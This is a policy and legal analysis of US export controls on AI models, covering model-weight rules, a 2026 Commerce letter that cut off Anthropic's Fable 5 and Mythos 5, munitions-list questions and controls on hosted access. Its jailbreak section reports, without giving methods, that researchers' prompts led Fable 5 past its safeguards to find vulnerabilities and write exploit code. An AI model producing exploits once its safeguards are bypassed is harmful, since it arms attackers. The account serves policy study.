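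Most of the moves in this comparison went the other way. Timing partly explains this, since five of the eight happened between 1992 and 1996, when the United States had no comparable rival. The 2014 satellite transfer fits Lind and Mastanduno's argument better than it first appears to, because Congress allowed easier sales to allies only while firmly barring sales to China. The August 2026 drone rule is harder to reconcile with their argument, since it removed the license requirement for many sales to Chinese civilians at a time of intense rivalry.

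## How has the United States classified AI models so far?

All U.S. export controls written specifically for AI models, or for software that trains them, have come from the Commerce Department. Commerce added a temporary list entry in 2020 and an entry for model weights in 2025, and it sent letters to one company in 2026. None of these controls was in force by December 2026. The temporary entry had expired, and Commerce had rescinded the entry for weights without enforcing it and withdrawn the company's license requirement after 18 days.

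### A temporary entry for image-analysis software

On January 6, 2020, BIS put a narrow class of AI software in 0D521, part of its temporary 0Y521 series. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) describes software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI that recognizes patterns in images, to analyze geospatial imagery such as satellite pictures. A program came under the entry only if it did all of the following:

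- let a user pick out objects on screen, such as vehicles or houses, as examples of what to look for and what to ignore
- adjusted the examples for differences in scale, color and rotation
- trained the network on those examples
- used the trained network to find the same kind of object in other images

Entry 0D521 required a license for exports to every country except Canada. It did not cover programs without the on-screen selection tool, even if they trained equally good networks. BIS was also studying broader controls on AI at the time, but Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) explained that 0D521 was not one of them.

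The United States proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. Because of the pandemic, the members did not formally meet in 2020 and had only limited discussions in 2021, so BIS extended the entry twice to give the proposal more time. BIS then let the entry expire, and the software became EAR99 on January 6, 2023. The June 2026 text of BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still lists the old entry, so a reader who misses the column of end dates could think the control still applies.

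### The entry for model weights

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in its last week in office. The rule mainly controlled advanced chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, the first American export control on model weights.

The entry covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

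The license requirement applied worldwide, with an exception for companies based in 18 close allies, such as Britain and Japan. For other buyers, Commerce would review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A foreign direct product rule extended the control to certain closed weights that companies produced abroad.

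BIS also worried that a foreign company could train a model inside the United States and take the weights home. It warned American cloud companies to watch for this when they train an advanced model for a foreign company's American subsidiary, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Commerce argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation. The announcement was only a press release, so 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS sent a related rule to the White House budget office in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

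Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. GAO concluded that it was, in a May 12 decision titled *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It advised exporters of advanced weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

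The uncertainty ended on November 19, 2026, when a new rule on remote access to chips formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the old rule and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new one.

Suppose an American company trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wanted to sell a copy of its weights to a bank in Brazil. Under the rule as written, it needed a license that Commerce would probably refuse. From May 2025 the rule still required the license, but Commerce had promised not to act if the company went ahead without one. 4E091 ceased to exist on November 19, 2026, so the company now probably needs no license unless BIS sends it a letter requiring one.

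### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic received such a letter three days after it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two new models that share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, for general use. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
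|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump orders a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for foreign access to both models, and Anthropic shuts them down worldwide |
| June 26 | Commerce frees Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations; OpenAI gives a small group access to GPT-5.6 |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls on both Anthropic models |
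| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June 12 letter. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

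Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The directive targeted foreigners but cut off American customers as well. It also alarmed some lawmakers in allied European countries, who called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

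The second letter, on June 26, let organizations on an attached list use Mythos 5, and extended access to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 remained controlled for another four days after the letter.

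### The two legal grounds

The June 12 letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, the part of the 2018 act's emerging-technology power that authorizes interim controls.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR**, which allows is-informed letters when an item might reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia.

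The EAR provision is a poor match for the letter's worldwide requirement, which restricted a Canadian software developer as much as a Chinese intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some basis for concern, but finds no precedent for applying this provision to every foreign person. Commerce could reply that an intelligence service can open an account from any country, so a control limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade.

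Lawyers also disagree about whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

Commerce also skipped some of the usual consultation. In a June 18 letter, four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

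In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that BIS doesn't necessarily consult other departments on an is-informed letter as it does on a license application. That answer is reasonable for the EAR provision, but it doesn't address the emerging-technology process the lawmakers had asked about. Commerce may think that "interim" controls can come before that process, but Kessler is not reported to have made that argument.

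Commerce did not use 4E091, even though it was still in the regulations that June. Commerce's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule explains this better than Harvard Law Review's suggestion that a list entry was unavailable because the administration had already rescinded the rule. The formal rescission was still five months away. The entry would also have done little to restrict ordinary customers, since it controlled model weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

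Unlike the 2022 Nvidia letter, the Anthropic letter applied to every country, and BIS did not follow it with public rules on the same products. The November 2026 rule added no controls on models.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

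The administration considered this very serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. He testified that the government had made its own assessment of the risks, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within Commerce, as the body that makes such assessments.

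Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and involved routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

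If Anthropic's tests are right, the controls did little to keep this ability from foreign hackers, who could get it from a Chinese model. But the tests don't rule out that a more determined attacker would have found something worse. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from those abilities, so an official could reasonably have treated a small breach as a warning. The case for an immediate worldwide control is weaker, because nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of harmful behavior.

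### What Anthropic agreed to

In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick based the withdrawal of the controls on three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The company reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious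 a jailbreak is.

None of these terms dealt with which countries or foreign customers could use the models, which is what an export license normally determines. Commerce had used an export control to get an American company to change how it tested and monitored its products everywhere, including in the United States. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick describing the outcome as Commerce having worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

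### Voluntary testing and GPT-5.6

The administration was already preparing a less strict system. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2, Trump told the National Security Agency to work with other agencies on a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. A model that scores above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare.

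The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "gets the balance right".

On June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI described the limits as a request rather than an order. Altman called the limited release "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration gave its "green light" for a broad launch twelve days later.

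The administration reportedly finished the testing framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether a participating company may also share its model with foreign governments. Just Security warned that a model could stay with the government and a few trusted partners indefinitely, because the order does not require a public release after the 30 days.

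### Is this a licensing system?

Critics with different politics argue that the government now licenses advanced AI models in practice. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where Conner is a vice president, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In its view, OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 knowing what had just happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that had expected this result when Trump signed the order, describes a system of involuntary preapproval in its essay *What Should Be Done* (2026).

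Kessler's testimony supports them. A congressman asked how the government could make the next AI company come forward if the system was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Critics also fear favoritism. When Commerce sent its letter, Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other.

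The government's case is that it had to act quickly. Writing a public rule takes months, and Commerce acted three days after Fable 5 came out. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, the CIA's director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

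Some outside experts also defend the voluntary approach. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, the center's Kristian Stout praised the June 2 order for not requiring every model to get "a federal permission slip". But Stout warned that the review could become gatekeeping that favors established companies. Just Security published the opposite complaint, that a voluntary system can't restrain a developer who refuses to take part.

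"Licensing" accurately describes what happened to Anthropic, because the June 12 letter required a license. It also describes the launch of GPT-5.6 fairly well, since OpenAI waited for the government's agreement. While the framework is secret, it is harder to know whether the term describes the treatment of later models. In one respect, developers have less protection than ordinary exporters, who can look up the rules for their products and apply under a set procedure.

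### The rules in December 2026

The November rule left the commercial list without an entry for model weights. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that BIS could create a new temporary entry, in the same series as 0D521, once it had identified the technical features of concern. Such an entry would give all developers the same threshold.

Several bills would give the government clearer powers or make it explain how it uses them. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would let BIS control remote use of controlled technology. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* describes two others. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing of advanced models, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would make Commerce tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.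 Members have also introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December.

Under Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November rule are AI chips, so a search of the newest regulations for "AI" alone can miss them.

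## Would a frontier AI model qualify for the munitions list?

Only the Commerce Department has written controls specifically for AI models, but the State Department could put a model on the munitions list if it found that the model gave "a critical military or intelligence advantage". Targeting software inside a weapon is already on the list, but a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, doesn't fit any existing entry well. State could still add a frontier model through Category XXI, the temporary category for unlisted items.

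### Entries that could cover AI

eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* has no entry for AI models or their weights, but several of its entries could cover particular AI systems because of what they do, who paid for them or why they were built.

| Entry | What it covers | What brings an item under it |
|---|---|---|
| VIII(h)(12) | Flight controls that let drones swarm or, if armed, coordinate their targeting | Capability |
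| IX(b)(4) | Software that can simulate battle management or the effects of listed weapons | Capability |
| XI(a)(7) | Electronic systems still in development | Defense Department funding |
| XI(b) | Software that analyzes intercepted signals | Design for intelligence purposes |
| XII(a) | Fire control, aiming and tracking systems | Function |
| XIII(b)(3) | Codebreaking software | Military or intelligence character |
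| XVII | Anything classified that no other entry covers | Classification |

The wording that brings software under XI(b) is officially temporary. The State Department rewrote the entry in 2014, then decided that exporters might think it no longer covered intelligence-analysis software. It restored the missing words in July 2015 and has repeatedly extended the temporary wording. In August 2026, it extended the wording for another two years.

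### Three versions of one model

Most of the entries above don't cover a general-purpose model that an American company trains to write text and code and interpret images, because the company didn't design it for a military or intelligence purpose. IX(b)(4) is less clear, since it covers software that "can be used" to simulate battle management, whatever its designer intended. A capable model can probably do that if a user asks. But ordinary programming tools can also be used to build such simulations, so State is unlikely to read the entry that broadly. DDTC has not said how the entry applies to AI.

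State could also designate the model because it has "the equivalent performance capabilities" of an item on the list, which the eCFR gives as a separate ground from the critical-advantage test. A general-purpose model might qualify this way if it analyzed intercepted radar signals as well as listed intelligence software does.

Otherwise State could use Category XXI. Officials would have to consider the model's function, its performance, and other countries' controls. Performance might favor listing the model, but foreign controls probably would not, since the Wassenaar members never adopted even the narrow American proposal on image-analysis software. DDTC has not said how capable a model must be for its advantage to count as critical.

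Now suppose the company fine-tunes a copy of the model for the Air Force, training it further on radar recordings and missile performance data. This version is much more likely to be a munition. XI(b) probably covers it if its purpose is to analyze signals for intelligence. XI(a)(7) might cover it if the Defense Department paid for the work, unless the contract identifies the system as intended for both civil and military use. DDTC has not said whether model weights count as an "electronic system" under that entry.

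The weights might also count as technical data. The eCFR's *Technical data* section treats software separately from other information needed to design or operate a defense article, but the ITAR can control both. Commerce classified weights as technology rather than software in its 2025 entry. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes them as essentially a model's "knowledge". The law firm Friling Law writes in its 2026 guide, *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, that weights may be controlled if they reflect the characteristics of a controlled weapon. The firm applies similar reasoning to training data, such as the results of simulated missions.

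That is a lawyer's opinion, and DDTC has not said how much controlled data makes a model controlled. Because of the see-through rule, a cautious company might worry that a single restricted manual among billions of training documents would make the whole model controlled. The company could argue that a model doesn't contain a manual it cannot reproduce, but there is no official guidance to rely on.

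Finally, suppose a weapons manufacturer uses the model to choose targets for an armed drone. The munitions list covers the targeting system under XII(a) and the drone's swarming controls under VIII(h)(12), even though the underlying model began as a civilian product.

The status of the model on its own is less certain. Under the eCFR definition of "specially designed", an unmodified commercial model could fall outside the catch-all entries and stay under Commerce when the company sells it separately, much like a thermal array that is also used in a rifle sight. DDTC has not said how much fine-tuning would make the copy in the weapon a different item.

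### The case for munitions treatment

A civilian model is easier to list under the current test than under the older one in the Code of Federal Regulations (1999), because an item no longer has to be designed for military use. The State Department also doesn't base its decisions on market size, so a model with hundreds of millions of civilian users could still qualify.

Offensive cyber ability is probably the strongest reason to list a model. An armed force that could quickly find unknown flaws in an enemy's networks might disable air defenses or read military plans. Mythos 5's hacking skills make it a more plausible munition than most models. But the State Department would need evidence that the advantage was critical. The vulnerabilities that prompted the June 2026 controls are weak evidence of that, because a Chinese model also found them in Anthropic's tests.

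A frontier model might also qualify because it could help design weapons. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all disclosed models whose biological expertise frequently exceeded that of human experts. It says those models probably still lacked critical skills for making a weapon, but expects that to change soon. Models have improved considerably since then.

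Military adoption is a weaker argument for listing a model, because an item's place on the munitions list doesn't depend on whether its buyers are military or civilian. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous warfare suggests that the department valued the company's models. But armies also buy office software, and adoption shows only that they find a product useful.

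### The case against

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a general-purpose commercial model with hundreds of millions of users is not a defense article. It contrasts such models with weapons, targeting algorithms and military hardware that inspectors can trace. Most of the munitions list does cover items of that kind, and most existing entries exclude a general-purpose model because it wasn't designed for a military purpose. The argument is weaker against Category XXI, which requires neither a military design purpose nor hardware that anyone can inspect.

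The practical costs may be a better argument. If State listed a general-purpose model:

- An Indian engineer at the company's California office would need State's authorization to work with its technical data.
- Teaching a French bank's employees to use the model would be a defense service.
- A German carmaker that built the weights into its dashboards would need State's consent to ship the cars abroad, under the see-through rule.

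Anthropic shut both models down for everyone in response to Commerce's June 2026 letter restricting foreigners, which shows how disruptive such a restriction can be. Under the ITAR, similar restrictions would normally apply worldwide and could last for years.

Putting models on the munitions list could also make them less safe by delaying safety tests. Many of the experts who test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon are foreign nationals. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an export authorization can take a month or more, while companies try to finish these tests within weeks. The ITAR exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't help, because they exclude controlled information about biological agents. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorization to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual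 licenses.

These costs aren't part of State's formal test, but they could affect how it uses its discretion. When State removed protected civil aircraft from the munitions list in August 2026, it considered the burden on American companies and kept only the missile defenses on the list. It could likewise leave a general-purpose AI model to Commerce and control the military version itself. That would work better for dangers that fine-tuning adds than for those already present in the original model.

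### Controlling an answer or controlling the model

A model can produce ITAR-controlled technical data even if the model itself is not a munition. The Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, tested whether this already happens and described the results in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security. It worked with an ITAR expert who had analyzed commodity jurisdiction requests for DDTC. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of defense articles.

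Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained more. The institute withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the rules.

The test was a proof of concept, and the institute didn't build a way to check whether the answers were accurate or measure how often the models gave controlled information. DDTC might also have disagreed with the expert about particular answers. Because the categories are secret, outsiders can't judge how serious the disclosures were. Still, the result suggests that developers cannot assume their models only repeat unrestricted information.

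The ITAR exclude information in the public domain, but only if it became public through certain channels, such as bookstores and libraries. The EAR have a broader exclusion that also covers information on open websites. If a model combined public facts into a design that nobody had published, neither exclusion would clearly apply, and giving that design privately to one user wouldn't publish it.

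Controlling a model's answer restricts one transfer of information, whereas putting the model on the munitions list would restrict even copies that people used only to write poetry or check invoices. Similarly, an engineer who knows how to build a missile needs permission to explain the design to a foreigner, but isn't classified as a munition.

The narrower approach is hard to apply to a chatbot. The institute argues that the company that offers a closed model is probably the exporter of the model's answers, and could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into giving a controlled answer. Yet deciding whether an answer is controlled can take an expert hours, and the company may not know the user's nationality. Blocking every technical question that might produce controlled information would make the model much less useful. Neither DDTC nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance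 when the institute published its results.

### Controlling the use instead

Commerce can also restrict dangerous uses without putting the model on either list. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the EAR's "catch-all" controls require a license for any otherwise unrestricted item that the exporter knows will help someone develop, make or use nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of such use, so a company can't escape the requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts.

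A separate rule prohibits Americans from supporting these weapons programs without authorization, even if they use a foreign or freely available model. In December 2022, Congress also let Commerce restrict Americans' support for foreign military, security and intelligence services more generally. An American who uses any AI system to help a foreigner develop a listed weapon may also be providing a defense service, which the ITAR restrict.

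These controls fit the danger more closely than a munitions listing does. A company could sell the same model to a hospital but not to a missile program. The controls are much weaker when the seller doesn't know who the customer is or what the customer wants the model for, as often happens with online accounts. They also offer little protection against a foreign company that uses its own model and no American help. The ban on supporting biological weapons is broad enough that some researchers might worry about violating it during a safety test. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should be legal, but want BIS to confirm it.

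### The precedent of intrusion software

Governments have already argued over how to control software whose main danger is hacking. In December 2013, the Wassenaar members added controls related to "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defenses to extract or alter data or run an outsider's instructions. The controls covered systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the know-how for developing it. They did not cover the intrusion software itself, so a traveler with an infected laptop would not need a license.

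The members acted after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. They put the controls on the dual-use list rather than the munitions list. The main worry was surveillance by police and security services, and companies also used similar tools to test their own networks.

Security researchers objected that the text covered much of their ordinary work. To explain a software flaw, a researcher often has to show how an attacker could exploit it. Sending that explanation to a foreign software company, or discussing it with a foreign colleague in the same office, could therefore require a license.

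BIS made these fears worse in May 2015 by proposing to require a license for exports to every country except Canada, with a presumption of denial for tools that could exploit previously unknown flaws. The proposal drew nearly 300 comments, and BIS did not adopt it. The United States then asked the other members for changes. Katie Moussouris, who later criticized the controls on Fable 5, helped the American delegation.

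In 2017, the members exempted information shared to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The rule created License Exception ACE, which allows exports to most private customers without individual licenses. The exception has tighter limits for countries such as China and Russia, particularly for government customers. It also excludes sales if the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

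In 2019, the Wassenaar members added software specially designed for military offensive cyber operations to their munitions list. They thus split hacking tools largely by purpose, even though military and civilian tools can use the same techniques.

This precedent favors Commerce control for a general-purpose model whose main danger is cyber, and munitions control for a version built for military attacks. A model fine-tuned specifically to write exploits falls between these cases. The existing dual-use entry for software that generates intrusion software might already cover it, and much of its trade with private customers could then qualify for License Exception ACE.

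The exception would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A company selling a specialized hacking tool can ask each buyer whose network it plans to test. A model's user may just ask it to find flaws in code, and the request can look the same whether the user wants to repair the program or break into it. Even so, the 2015 dispute shows the risk of a broad restriction with no exception for defenders, who need to share the same information quickly, often across borders.

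## Can export controls reach hosted models and published weights?

The Commerce Department can require a license to send a copy of a model's unpublished weights abroad. But most people who use AI models use hosted ones and never receive a copy of the weights, so it is doubtful whether the company has exported anything. Open-weight models can be downloaded by anyone, but Commerce's rules exclude most published information from export controls, and the First Amendment may limit how far Commerce can change those rules.

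### Three opinions on cloud computing

Between 2009 and 2014, BIS advised companies three times on how the EAR apply to computing over the internet.

In the first case, a company wanted to rent out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer, so the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. It would be exporting if it sent them controlled software or nonpublic manuals. It also still could not knowingly help anyone build chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries build missiles.

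The 2011 opinion dealt with foreign technicians who maintain a provider's servers. BIS reasoned that the provider does not export its customers' data, so giving a technician access to servers that hold the data is not a deemed export. Export Law Blog thought this was hard to reconcile with the usual rule that showing technical data to foreigners is an export. DeButts (2014) explained that the opinion covers only the customers' content, so giving a foreign employee access to the provider's own controlled technology may still require a license. An AI company could not rely on the opinion for foreign engineers who work directly with controlled weights.

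The third opinion covers the case closest to a hosted AI model. It concerned programs that customers use on the seller's server without downloading them, including encryption products that the seller needed a license to send to some foreign governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found "no export of software" and therefore no basis for requiring a license. A foreign ministry could use a program on a server in the United States without a license, even if the seller needed one to send it a copy.

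A user in Toronto who sends a prompt to a model in Virginia is in much the same position as that ministry. The user's data goes to the server and an answer comes back, but the model stays in Virginia.

The opinions still leave Commerce some room to control hosted models. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that they depend on particular facts and were never meant as a complete set of rules. BIS also noted in 2014 that technology might be exported even if software was not, which could happen if a model's answer contained controlled missile data. The provider in the 2009 case could not see the programs its customers ran, but an AI company builds the system that writes the answers, so it would have a harder time arguing that only the user is responsible for them.

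### The June 2026 letter and the Legion lawsuit

Commerce's letter to Anthropic departed from these opinions by requiring a license for foreigners to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Anthropic's servers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as stretching laws about transfers of technology to cover "the mere usage" of a model. An is-informed letter can require a license for an export that did not need one before, but it can't make an activity count as an export if it isn't one already.

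The argument therefore depends partly on what counts as a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone using Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce could reply that large numbers of answers can reveal a good deal about a model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on many answers from another, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. That comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. Distillation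 is also a better reason to limit mass querying than to stop one Canadian developer from asking for help with a program.

That developer's employer may well have been Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its platform on Fable 5 and had staff working from Canada. On June 23, Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington (*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*). It asked the judge to vacate the order and indicated it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

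Legion argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The emergency powers act, the legal basis for most American sanctions, bars the President from restricting "informational materials", and Legion claimed that this protects the model. But Commerce had cited the Export Control Reform Act, which contains no such limit.

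Legion also argued that no export classification covers access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. This argument is weak by itself, because is-informed letters can apply to items with no list entry. Legion's case is stronger if it can show that there was no export.

Legion also faced procedural obstacles. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so a challenger must show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce also withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and courts usually dismiss a case when there is nothing left to stop. They can keep it if the government might easily do the same thing again, and Legion could point out that Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the controls. The case appears to have produced no ruling by early December 2026, so no court has ruled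 on Commerce's theory.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

Congress could settle most of the dispute by making remote access a separate category alongside exports. The Remote Access Security Act would do this by amending the 2018 act. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the Banking Committee. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

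The House bill covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The Secretary of Commerce must first determine that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The weights on a server in Virginia are an item under the EAR, so the bill could cover the user in Toronto. It could also cover an Indian engineer in Chicago, because the definition does not require the user to be abroad. Commerce would still have to write rules about which items and customers need a license.

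The sponsors were thinking mainly of chips. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. The Senate text gives examples of renters who train models that could help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or support abusive surveillance. Someone who only asks a finished model questions does not fit these examples, but the general definition is broad enough to include hosted models.

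The bill's sponsors made statements that count against Commerce's position on Anthropic. They explained in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. McCormick went further and said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone abroad used American chips remotely. If BIS could not require a license for remote use of a chip, it is hard to see how it could require one for remote use of a model on the same server. Still, courts give little weight to what later members of Congress think an earlier law means.

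### Reaching remote users through the hardware

In November 2026, Commerce restricted remote use without waiting for the bill, through a BIS rule that controls chips when they are shipped to an overseas data center. Shipping a chip to Malaysia is plainly an export, so Commerce can make the license depend on who will use the chip.

A chip seller now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. If a data center takes on such a customer after it receives the chips, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that already had these customers must obtain a license by February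 17, 2027, or risk losing access to future exports.

BIS decides these applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows, because it did not think they posed the same security threat. It began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it thought buyers were especially likely to divert them. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

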